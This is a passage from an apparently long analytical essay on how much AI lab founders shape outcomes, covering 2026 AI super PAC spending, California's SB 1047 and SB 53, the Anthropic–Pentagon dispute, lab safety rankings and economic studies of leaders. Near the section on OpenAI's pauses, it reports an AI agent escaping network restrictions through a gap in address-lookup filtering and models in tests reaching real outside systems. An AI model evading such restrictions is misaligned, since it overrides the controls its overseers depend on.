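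Brockman's change of mind probably made little difference, because Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent and would have had little use for another $25 million. His first gift mattered more. The network raised about $81 million and spent roughly $60 million on ads, advocacy and overheads, so without the Brockmans it would have run out of money a little before the end of the campaign. It would still have existed, because Andreessen and Horowitz had provided most of its funding.

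Ron Conway, an early investor in many Silicon Valley companies, broke publicly with Fairshake and Andreessen Horowitz in 2024 because he was angry at Fairshake's spending against a Democratic senator. A year later he was among the backers of Leading the Future (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*), and he gave it $500,000. In this one case, a quarrel between donors lasted only until their aims aligned again.

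### Manhattan, South Carolina and Texas

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the largest AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million on ads against him, and groups that favoured regulation then spent heavily to support him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts those groups' total at $19 million, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million for Public First. The tracker lists $13.2 million from Public First's super PACs. Some of the gap comes from other donors, such as Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged $3.5 million (Brown, Izaguirre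 and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. The attack ads may not have decided the race, since Bores had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher was the favourite, with $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so even if Leading the Future's $8 million did decide the race, it only replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

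Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. That influence could be large without showing up in election results. But the Illinois legislature passed a strong AI safety bill, SB 315, while the ads against Bores were still running, so the spending did not deter legislators everywhere.

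In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close race, putting about $5 million behind the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The money may have hurt Graham by tying her to an unpopular industry, though we can't separate that effect from a bad night for Republicans generally.

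Leading the Future appears to have succeeded in Texas. Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who went on to win a Republican primary for the House, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. If it helped him win, it did so by presenting him as a good Republican, and he could reasonably conclude that he owed the AI industry something.

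AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, so the industry seems to have expected these losses. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

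### Why a high win rate proves little

Fairshake announced after the election that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races it spent in, about 92%. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A super PAC that picked sides in those 18 races by coin toss would have won about nine. Adding the 74 safe races gives 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. Fairshake's win rate therefore comes almost entirely from its choice of races, and it could have raised the rate further by adding safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) finds that, across the crypto and AI groups together, the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided.

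A loss doesn't prove that the spending was ineffective, either. Donors may spend most where their candidate is in trouble, and spending by one side attracts spending by the other, as it did in Manhattan. A proper test would compare similar candidates, some of whom were chosen at random to receive the money, but no super PAC has run one.

### What a donation buys

Donors might care less about who wins than about having access to the winner. In 2016, the *American Journal of Political Science* published the first randomised field experiment on whether donations lead to such access, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman.

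Researchers worked with a political organisation that was asking members of Congress to co-sponsor a bill. The organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and groups of its members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. The invitations differed only in how they described these visitors. Emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them local campaign donors, and emails to the other 127 called them local constituents.

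The member of Congress or the chief of staff made themselves available to 12.5% of the groups described as donors and 2.4% of those described as constituents. When other senior staff are included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%, a more than threefold difference. These percentages represent few offices, about eight against three for the top level of access, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. But because the descriptions were randomly assigned, the gap can't be explained by donors being better connected or already agreeing with the politician.

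The experiment measured who came to a meeting, not whether anybody changed a vote afterwards. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about forty studies of votes in 2003 and found that in roughly three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. Access could still matter on technical questions, including many AI rules, where few voters are watching and a legislator needs someone to explain what a bill would do. But the donors in the experiment were ordinary people who had given directly to campaigns, and someone who gives $25 million to a super PAC could probably get a meeting anyway.

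Companies also pay for access through lobbyists. Eleven large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta alone spent $7.1 million. At that rate they would spend about $80 million in a year, roughly what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races over the election cycle. Lobbying is a steady corporate expense that would probably continue under a new chief executive, while the super PACs depended on a few donors who could stop giving, as Brockman did.

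### SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

State legislatures gave these individuals more to fight over than Congress did. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

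The California Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer, when Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, campaigned against it. Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

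Musk wrote on 26 August 2024 that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. This is one of the clearer cases of a founder acting against his company's narrow interest, because xAI was building models large enough for the law to cover. He also had a personal reason to support the bill, since it would have burdened OpenAI, which he had sued again three weeks earlier. But it would have burdened both companies equally, and he had called for regulation for years before he founded xAI or fell out with OpenAI, so conviction is the better explanation. That conviction was not very durable, as by the end of 2025 xAI was suing California over a different law that required AI developers to disclose information about their training data.

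More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs also signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them against their employers' stated positions. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but OpenAI fought a much milder state bill the next year. The two positions are consistent if he sincerely wanted a single national authority, but OpenAI did not have to worry that Congress would soon create one.

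Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public false confidence. He then asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do next.

Their report shaped SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework (the company's rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses), report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown switch, or create the liability for catastrophes that the industry had most disliked. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company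 worth more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Critics say the company wants rules that would hamper its competitors, and its interest is a fair reason for suspicion. The charge is weaker in this case because the revenue threshold spares small rivals most of the burden, and large ones already publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already publishes one too, so the bill it endorsed required little new of it.

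Wiener was perhaps the most important individual here. Other legislators might have written an AI safety bill, as Bores did in New York. But SB 53, the bill that became law, reflected what the governor and the largest companies would accept, and its differences from SB 1047 are a good measure of how much they could remove from Wiener's plan.

### The fight over federal preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, while Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that it was too blunt. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That winter, supporters tried and failed to add federal preemption to the annual defence bill. Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump then signed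 an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, though an executive order can't itself cancel a state law.

The Senate vote is strong evidence that rich individuals did not control the outcome. Some of the wealthiest people in the country wanted the ban, but Republican governors, child safety groups and state legislators of both parties opposed it and won easily. Leading the Future launched the next month and, with its affiliated non-profit, spent $10 million on a campaign for preemption.

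By the summer of 2026 the network was praising state laws it had once fought. Its non-profit endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after the bill had passed and OpenAI had endorsed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, whose author it had spent millions to defeat. OpenAI was now promoting the California, New York and Illinois laws as a model for federal rules. Transformer's interpretation is that the network was following OpenAI's change of position. Another explanation is that both organisations saw AI becoming less popular and wanted to look reasonable before the November elections. The network was not simply following its largest donor, because Andreessen Horowitz, which had given twice as much as the Brockmans, had been the more consistent opponent of state laws.

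Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws. If so, the split between the Amodeis and OpenAI was a distant cause of the whole contest. But Andreessen Horowitz had fought SB 1047 before any AI super PAC existed, and most of the bill's support came from legislators and advocacy groups. The industry would therefore have had legislation to spend against even without Anthropic.

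### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

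Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the end of that week to accept. Officials threatened either to use a Cold War-era production law to force the company to supply the technology or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to replace them, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label.

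OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night. Altman said it contained the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law, its own technical safeguards and its engineers' involvement to enforce the limits. After complaints from users and staff, it added explicit wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed.

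Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public statements. In Washington, Anthropic challenged the label separately under a procurement law. The federal appeals court there refused on 8 April to suspend the label but agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument set for 19 May. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

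There was plenty of personal hostility. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex". Amodei wrote in a memo to his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or praised him. He contrasted this with OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025, in addition to the money for Leading the Future. After the memo leaked, Amodei apologised for its tone.

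The disagreement itself can be explained without personal motives. The Pentagon wanted every supplier to give it the same freedom, and Hegseth's order came weeks before the public quarrel. Any lab that insisted on a veto would have had trouble keeping its contract, and the government could turn to OpenAI and xAI, which were willing to accept broader terms.

The punishment is harder to explain that way. As Judge Lin pointed out, if the Pentagon did not trust Claude, it could have stopped using it. Declaring an American company a security risk and banning it across the government went far beyond that. The closest comparison is OpenAI, which claimed the same limits and got a contract within hours. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's terms were looser. That difference explains why the Pentagon preferred OpenAI, but not why it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. My best guess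 is that a lab with friendlier leaders would have lost the contract but avoided most of the punishment.

Altman seems to have been motivated more by business than by revenge, whatever he thought of Amodei. He publicly opposed the supply-chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer his terms to every lab, which would have helped Anthropic. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They gained nothing commercially from helping a competitor, but if the government could label Anthropic this way, it could later do the same to their employers.

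## Whether labs with different founders behave differently

One way to test the personal account is to compare labs where a founder or founding team dominates (xAI, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek) with labs where appointed managers run AI research inside a large company (Google DeepMind and Microsoft). OpenAI falls between the two groups because Altman co-founded and leads it but has no controlling stake.

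The division is rough. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind as an Alphabet employee, but he had also co-founded it. Larry Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin still hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to run its consumer AI, also co-founded DeepMind. Microsoft is the only one of the six companies whose own founders can no longer control it.

### Where the money came from

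Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a team of eleven researchers, several from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. He argued that an AI built to be curious about the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. Investors gave xAI $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. Musk could also draw on his other companies. He redirected 12,000 Nvidia processors from Tesla to X, his social network, and then merged X with xAI in March 2025. Investors were backing many language-model start-ups by then, so his name probably affected how much xAI raised more than whether it could raise money at all.

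Zuckerberg's special shares give him about 61% of Meta's votes, so he did not have to persuade investors. After Meta's language model Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, he personally recruited researchers for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the group. Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's side replied that only a few senior people could get offers of that size.

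Appointed managers had already made smaller deals of the same kind. Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million when it hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and Google paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. Zuckerberg's control therefore seems to explain the size and speed of Meta's campaign, but not the tactic.

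Of all these labs, DeepSeek came closest to depending on one man's fortune and conviction. Liang Wenfeng funded it with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded that uses AI to trade Chinese shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors before American export controls cut off the supply in October 2022, and Liang set up DeepSeek the next year. He told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that venture capitalists wanted to cash out sooner than basic research allowed, and later that his problem was the chip ban, not money.

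Anthropic's founders had no fortune of that kind. After raising money from Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, they turned to Google, a direct competitor, and to Amazon, which had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Google DeepMind's managers ask Alphabet for their budget. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and relied mainly on its models. Until October 2025, their contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own.

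### Musk's millions and corporate billions

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to about $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend the roughly $38 million that Musk gave OpenAI over several years in 27 minutes, and the $1 billion pledged at OpenAI's launch in about twelve hours.

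Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so it overstates spending on frontier AI. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk because he gave when the field was small, but Alphabet's capital spending was already about $10 billion in 2015, the year OpenAI launched. Musk never came close to matching Google's budget, but the team he helped pay for later partnered with Microsoft, which had a budget of that size.

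Amazon, which a hired manager has run since 2021, plans to spend the most. Zuckerberg plans to spend the least in dollars, but that is about 70% of Meta's 2025 revenue, compared with about half at Alphabet and less than a third at Amazon. Meta also has no large cloud business that could rent out the machines if its own AI failed. A founder whom shareholders can't remove may well make a bet that a hired manager would scale back, but competition alone seems enough to produce spending of more than $100 billion a year.

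### What the safety scores measure

The broadest comparison of the labs' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. It also sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

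Two studies address narrower questions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave low marks for vague wording such as "may consider". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward into 30 yes-or-no questions, and answered them using what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

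| Lab | Who runs it | Safety Index, 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | White House promises, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Co-founder without a controlling stake | C (2.28) | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | Manager, also its founder, until August 2026 | C (2.01) | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | Managers | not graded | 18% | 73% |
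| Meta | Founder with voting control | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | Founder | F (0.65) | 16% | did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Founder | F (0.47) | none published | did not sign |

The four founder-run labs in the table ranked first, fourth, seventh and eighth of the nine labs in the Index, and Google DeepMind ranked third. Having a founder in charge therefore doesn't reliably make a lab careful or careless. But founder-run labs seem to differ from one another more than the large companies' labs do, which fits the idea that founders matter.

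The framework scores offer less support for a founder advantage. The founder-run labs, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, average 23.7%, compared with 19% for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Without Anthropic, the founder-run average drops to 18.5%, so any advantage is specific to Anthropic.

Changes over time are also hard to explain by the founders' character. Fortune (2025) reported that the Index ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth in December 2025. By the following summer, xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth, though Musk and Zuckerberg were still in charge. Either their attention shifted or something other than the founders changed the grades.

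### Scorers and disclosure

One reason for such movement is that the scores partly measure how much a company tells the scorers. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, while Meta did. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others, including the rules on whistleblowing, so a lab with good private practices and a small communications team would score badly.

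Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. In the White House study, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Meta is five questions. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers, so they initially disagreed on about seven questions per company. They settled these by discussion, but the order of the top five could easily have come out differently. The gap between these companies and Apple, which kept 13% of its promises by this measure, is much more reliable.

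Some questions also fit some companies badly. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks on the question about watermarking them. Meta scored zero for protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but that promise makes less sense for a company that was publishing its main models for anyone to download.

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's safety framework one point above Google DeepMind's, whereas AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they judged only the written frameworks, in which Meta described threats in more detail and Google hedged more. AI Lab Watch also counted safety research, and Google had published more of it. Written frameworks can also mislead because labs may not follow them. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although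 the company had promised in its framework to share such results.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 items of disclosure, such as training data and computing power. xAI scored 14 and IBM 95. The five largest labs it covered from the industry's Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. Of six companies covered in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025, though their leaders hadn't changed.

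These rankings are not fully independent of one another. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the frameworks domain. Tallinn co-founded the institute and invested in Anthropic, which the institute ranks first. That connection is a reason to suspect bias, but Anthropic also comes first or second in the two narrower studies, and the institute gave xAI an F despite an early gift from Musk.

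### How the labs came to resemble each other

Nearly all of these labs trained ever larger language models, sold access to them and sought vast amounts of outside capital. Musk, for example, registered xAI as a public benefit corporation, which has to consider the public interest as well as profit. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. In July 2025 Zuckerberg, until then the best-known advocate of publishing models openly, wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

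Safety promises have also moved in the same direction. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's retreat, in February 2026, drew the most attention. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use. The reviewers gave no lab more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

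Competition is a plausible cause because some of the frameworks mention it. OpenAI's allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg disagree about much, including how dangerous AI is, so it is unlikely that all four independently changed their minds in the same period.

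Governments also push the labs to behave alike, regardless of who founded them. OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework in May to show how its practices match Californian and European law. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, just as it had told Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

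But part of the convergence comes from how these studies choose labs. The Future of Life Institute picks companies partly by their place on a leaderboard of released models, so a founder who refused to scale up or to release anything would not appear. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised money to do research without selling products, and none of these studies scores it. Labs that stay at the frontier have to be large and well funded, whatever their founders wanted. Founders may therefore have more choice about whether to compete at the frontier than about how their labs behave once they do.

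Laws don't always make labs behave alike, either. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral, a French lab that signed the Seoul pledge and is subject to the EU's AI Act, came last in the 2026 Index.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

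In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a finished model, although the insiders' accounts of Altman and Amodei suggest that Anthropic would stop when its models became dangerous and OpenAI would carry on.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face hack in July. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI also announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and had kept its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing as the activity being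 monitored.

The second pause began after an AI agent escaped its network restrictions on 20 September. While working on an information-retrieval task, the agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. Monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the run involved.

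On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It persisted longer with its tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Some of this can be explained without a change in Altman's character. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model with critical abilities. Employees were resigning, former researchers were issuing warnings, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the company shelved the model. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to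 its $200-a-month plan in September. A company loses less money by pausing training when it can use the same chips to serve waiting customers.

These explanations weaken the favorable evidence about Altman, but the prediction still fails. The framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendations, so he could have looked for a way around it. He proposed that rival labs pause too, but OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for them. In July the Future of Life Institute had written that every lab's support for a pause depended on others stopping too. OpenAI's halts were short and intended to fix its own security, not to slow the field, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a long pause alone. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra by early September and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, in November.

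Anthropic had similar accidents when three of its tests let models reach real systems outside the test environment. It then froze some of its reinforcement learning and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报. The two labs took much the same steps even though their leaders distrust each other, so accidents and public alarm probably explain the pauses better than either man's character does.

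Musk fits the theory just as poorly. He voiced fears about AI earlier and more loudly than almost any other founder, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But the Index's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexualised images of minors. A founder's fear of AI doesn't predict that his lab will be careful, at least when he also believes he has to win.

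A founder's character shows more clearly in a product's content. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. Commercial pressure did not require this, and no other major lab's chatbot is known to consult its owner's opinions.

### Too few labs, too many differences

This comparison can't settle whether founders matter, because there are so few labs. Of the five labs in the table that the Index graded and that fit either category, only Google DeepMind is manager-run. If founders made no difference, it would still rank first by chance one time in five. Researchers usually look for a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, so no ranking of these five labs could have met that standard.

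Differences between labs may also reflect where founders and staff choose to work. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are more likely to join Anthropic, where they write the frameworks and evaluations that earn it good grades. The founders may have caused this through hiring, but the same pattern would arise if those researchers had simply needed somewhere to work.

The labs also have different customers. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, while xAI developed alongside a social network. National rules also complicate the comparison. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework either, and the Index's reviewers thought that the Chinese labs' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment. DeepSeek's F may therefore be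 weak evidence about Liang.

A change of leader within one lab would be better evidence, because the company's owner, customers and regulators would stay the same. Google DeepMind had such a change in August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis. The Index only used evidence up to June, so its next edition could be the first to grade the lab under Kavukcuoglu. But Hassabis is still at Alphabet, and the summer's accidents have changed safety practices across the industry, so it would be hard to attribute a change in the lab's grade to Kavukcuoglu.

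## Statistical studies of how much individual leaders matter

A leader's effect is hard to measure because leaders seldom change at random. Boards dismiss chief executives when profits fall, and voters remove presidents during recessions. If things then improve, the new leader gets the credit for a recovery that might have come anyway. Organisations also choose leaders who suit their plans. A board that has already decided to cut costs will hire a cost-cutter, and the cuts will then look like his idea.

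This kind of bias can reverse a result. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied start-ups that had raised venture capital. In a simple comparison, companies did worse after replacing a founder, probably because investors replaced founders mainly at companies already in trouble. To correct for this, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 US states made to their non-compete laws between 1995 and 2016. Non-compete agreements stop employees from joining a rival, so these changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire regardless of how a particular start-up was doing. With this correction, replacing the founder improved performance.

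Researchers can also avoid this problem by studying sudden deaths. A heart attack or plane crash removes a leader at a moment that has little to do with how the organisation is performing, so it can serve as a natural experiment, as the FTX collapse did for safety funding.

### Presidents and autocrats

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an economic crisis might provoke an assassination, and the cases with too little growth data, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its average in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death.

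On average, growth neither rose nor fell after these deaths. There was no reason to expect that it would, since some of the dead had been good for growth and others terrible. Jones and Olken asked instead whether growth changed by more than usual. If leaders made no difference, the gap between the two five-year averages would be about as large around a death as at any other time. In fact the variance of the gap (a measure of how widely it spreads) was 1.312 times its normal size. We can work out the leaders' influence from that ratio:

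influence = 6.0 × √((1.312 − 1) ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5

The 6.0 is the standard deviation of annual growth in these countries, in percentage points, and the 5 is the number of years in each average. By this estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five-sixths of all leaders, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. This assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, the true influence is larger.

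Jones and Olken estimated the effect at 2.1 percentage points for autocrats and detected none in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was much stronger where there was no legislature or political party. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died.

Mao is an unusually clear case. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contribution of individual leaders and found that few had a statistically significant effect on growth. This is compatible with the result from the deaths of 57 leaders, because growth is so erratic that an effect can be detectable across all 57 but not in almost any single leader's career. This problem is worse for AI founders. We can be fairly confident that some of them matter, but we can't say how much Altman or Amodei does.

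### Founders of young companies

For companies, the best evidence comes from *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), which used Norwegian tax and company records to follow 16,127 firms founded between 1999 and 2007, each with a founder who owned more than half the shares. By the end of 2010, 205 of these founders had died. They were older and richer than the other founders, so Becker and Hvide matched each of their firms with a similar one, founded in the same year, whose founder was still alive.

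Over the next five years, sales at the firms that lost their founder were about 51% lower than at the matched firms, and assets were 59% lower. About 20% of them went bankrupt before 2010, compared with 10% of the matched firms. Firms that closed are counted as having no sales, so the 51% figure overstates the loss at firms that stayed open. But the gap did not narrow with time, so the confusion of the first few months is unlikely to explain it.

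To test whether young firms suffer as much from the sudden death of any chief executive as from that of a founder, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of 142 founders who were also chief executives with those of 114 chief executives who were not founders. The founders' deaths did much more damage. The deaths of founders who did not work at the firm did far less, so the money founders had put in does not explain the effect.

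The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. In the smaller sample, Becker and Hvide had found no effect at firms with more than about eight employees and only weak effects at firms older than seven years. With more deaths to study, they found that sales at larger start-ups fell by about 60%. Firms more than eight years old also suffered lasting losses, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* (2021). Companies may therefore depend on their founders for longer than the first results suggested.

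The rest of the founding team matters too. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) covers American start-ups launched between 1990 and 2015. About 25,000 of them lost a founder or an important early employee and ended up with fewer staff, less revenue and lower productivity, according to NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*. Becker and Hvide's first paper found no significant effect when a minority owner who worked at the firm died, but it covered far fewer cases. If the American result is right, OpenAI lost more when a group left together in 2020 than it would have lost if only Dario Amodei had left.

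### Do managers have a style?

The evidence is much less clear for hired managers of large companies. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers who moved from one company to another. If a company borrows heavily under one manager, and his next company starts borrowing heavily too, the habit is probably his rather than the first company's. Bertrand and Schoar gave each manager a "fixed effect", a term in their equations that captures whatever stays the same about him wherever he works. These terms explained a good deal of the differences between companies in investment, borrowing and organisation.

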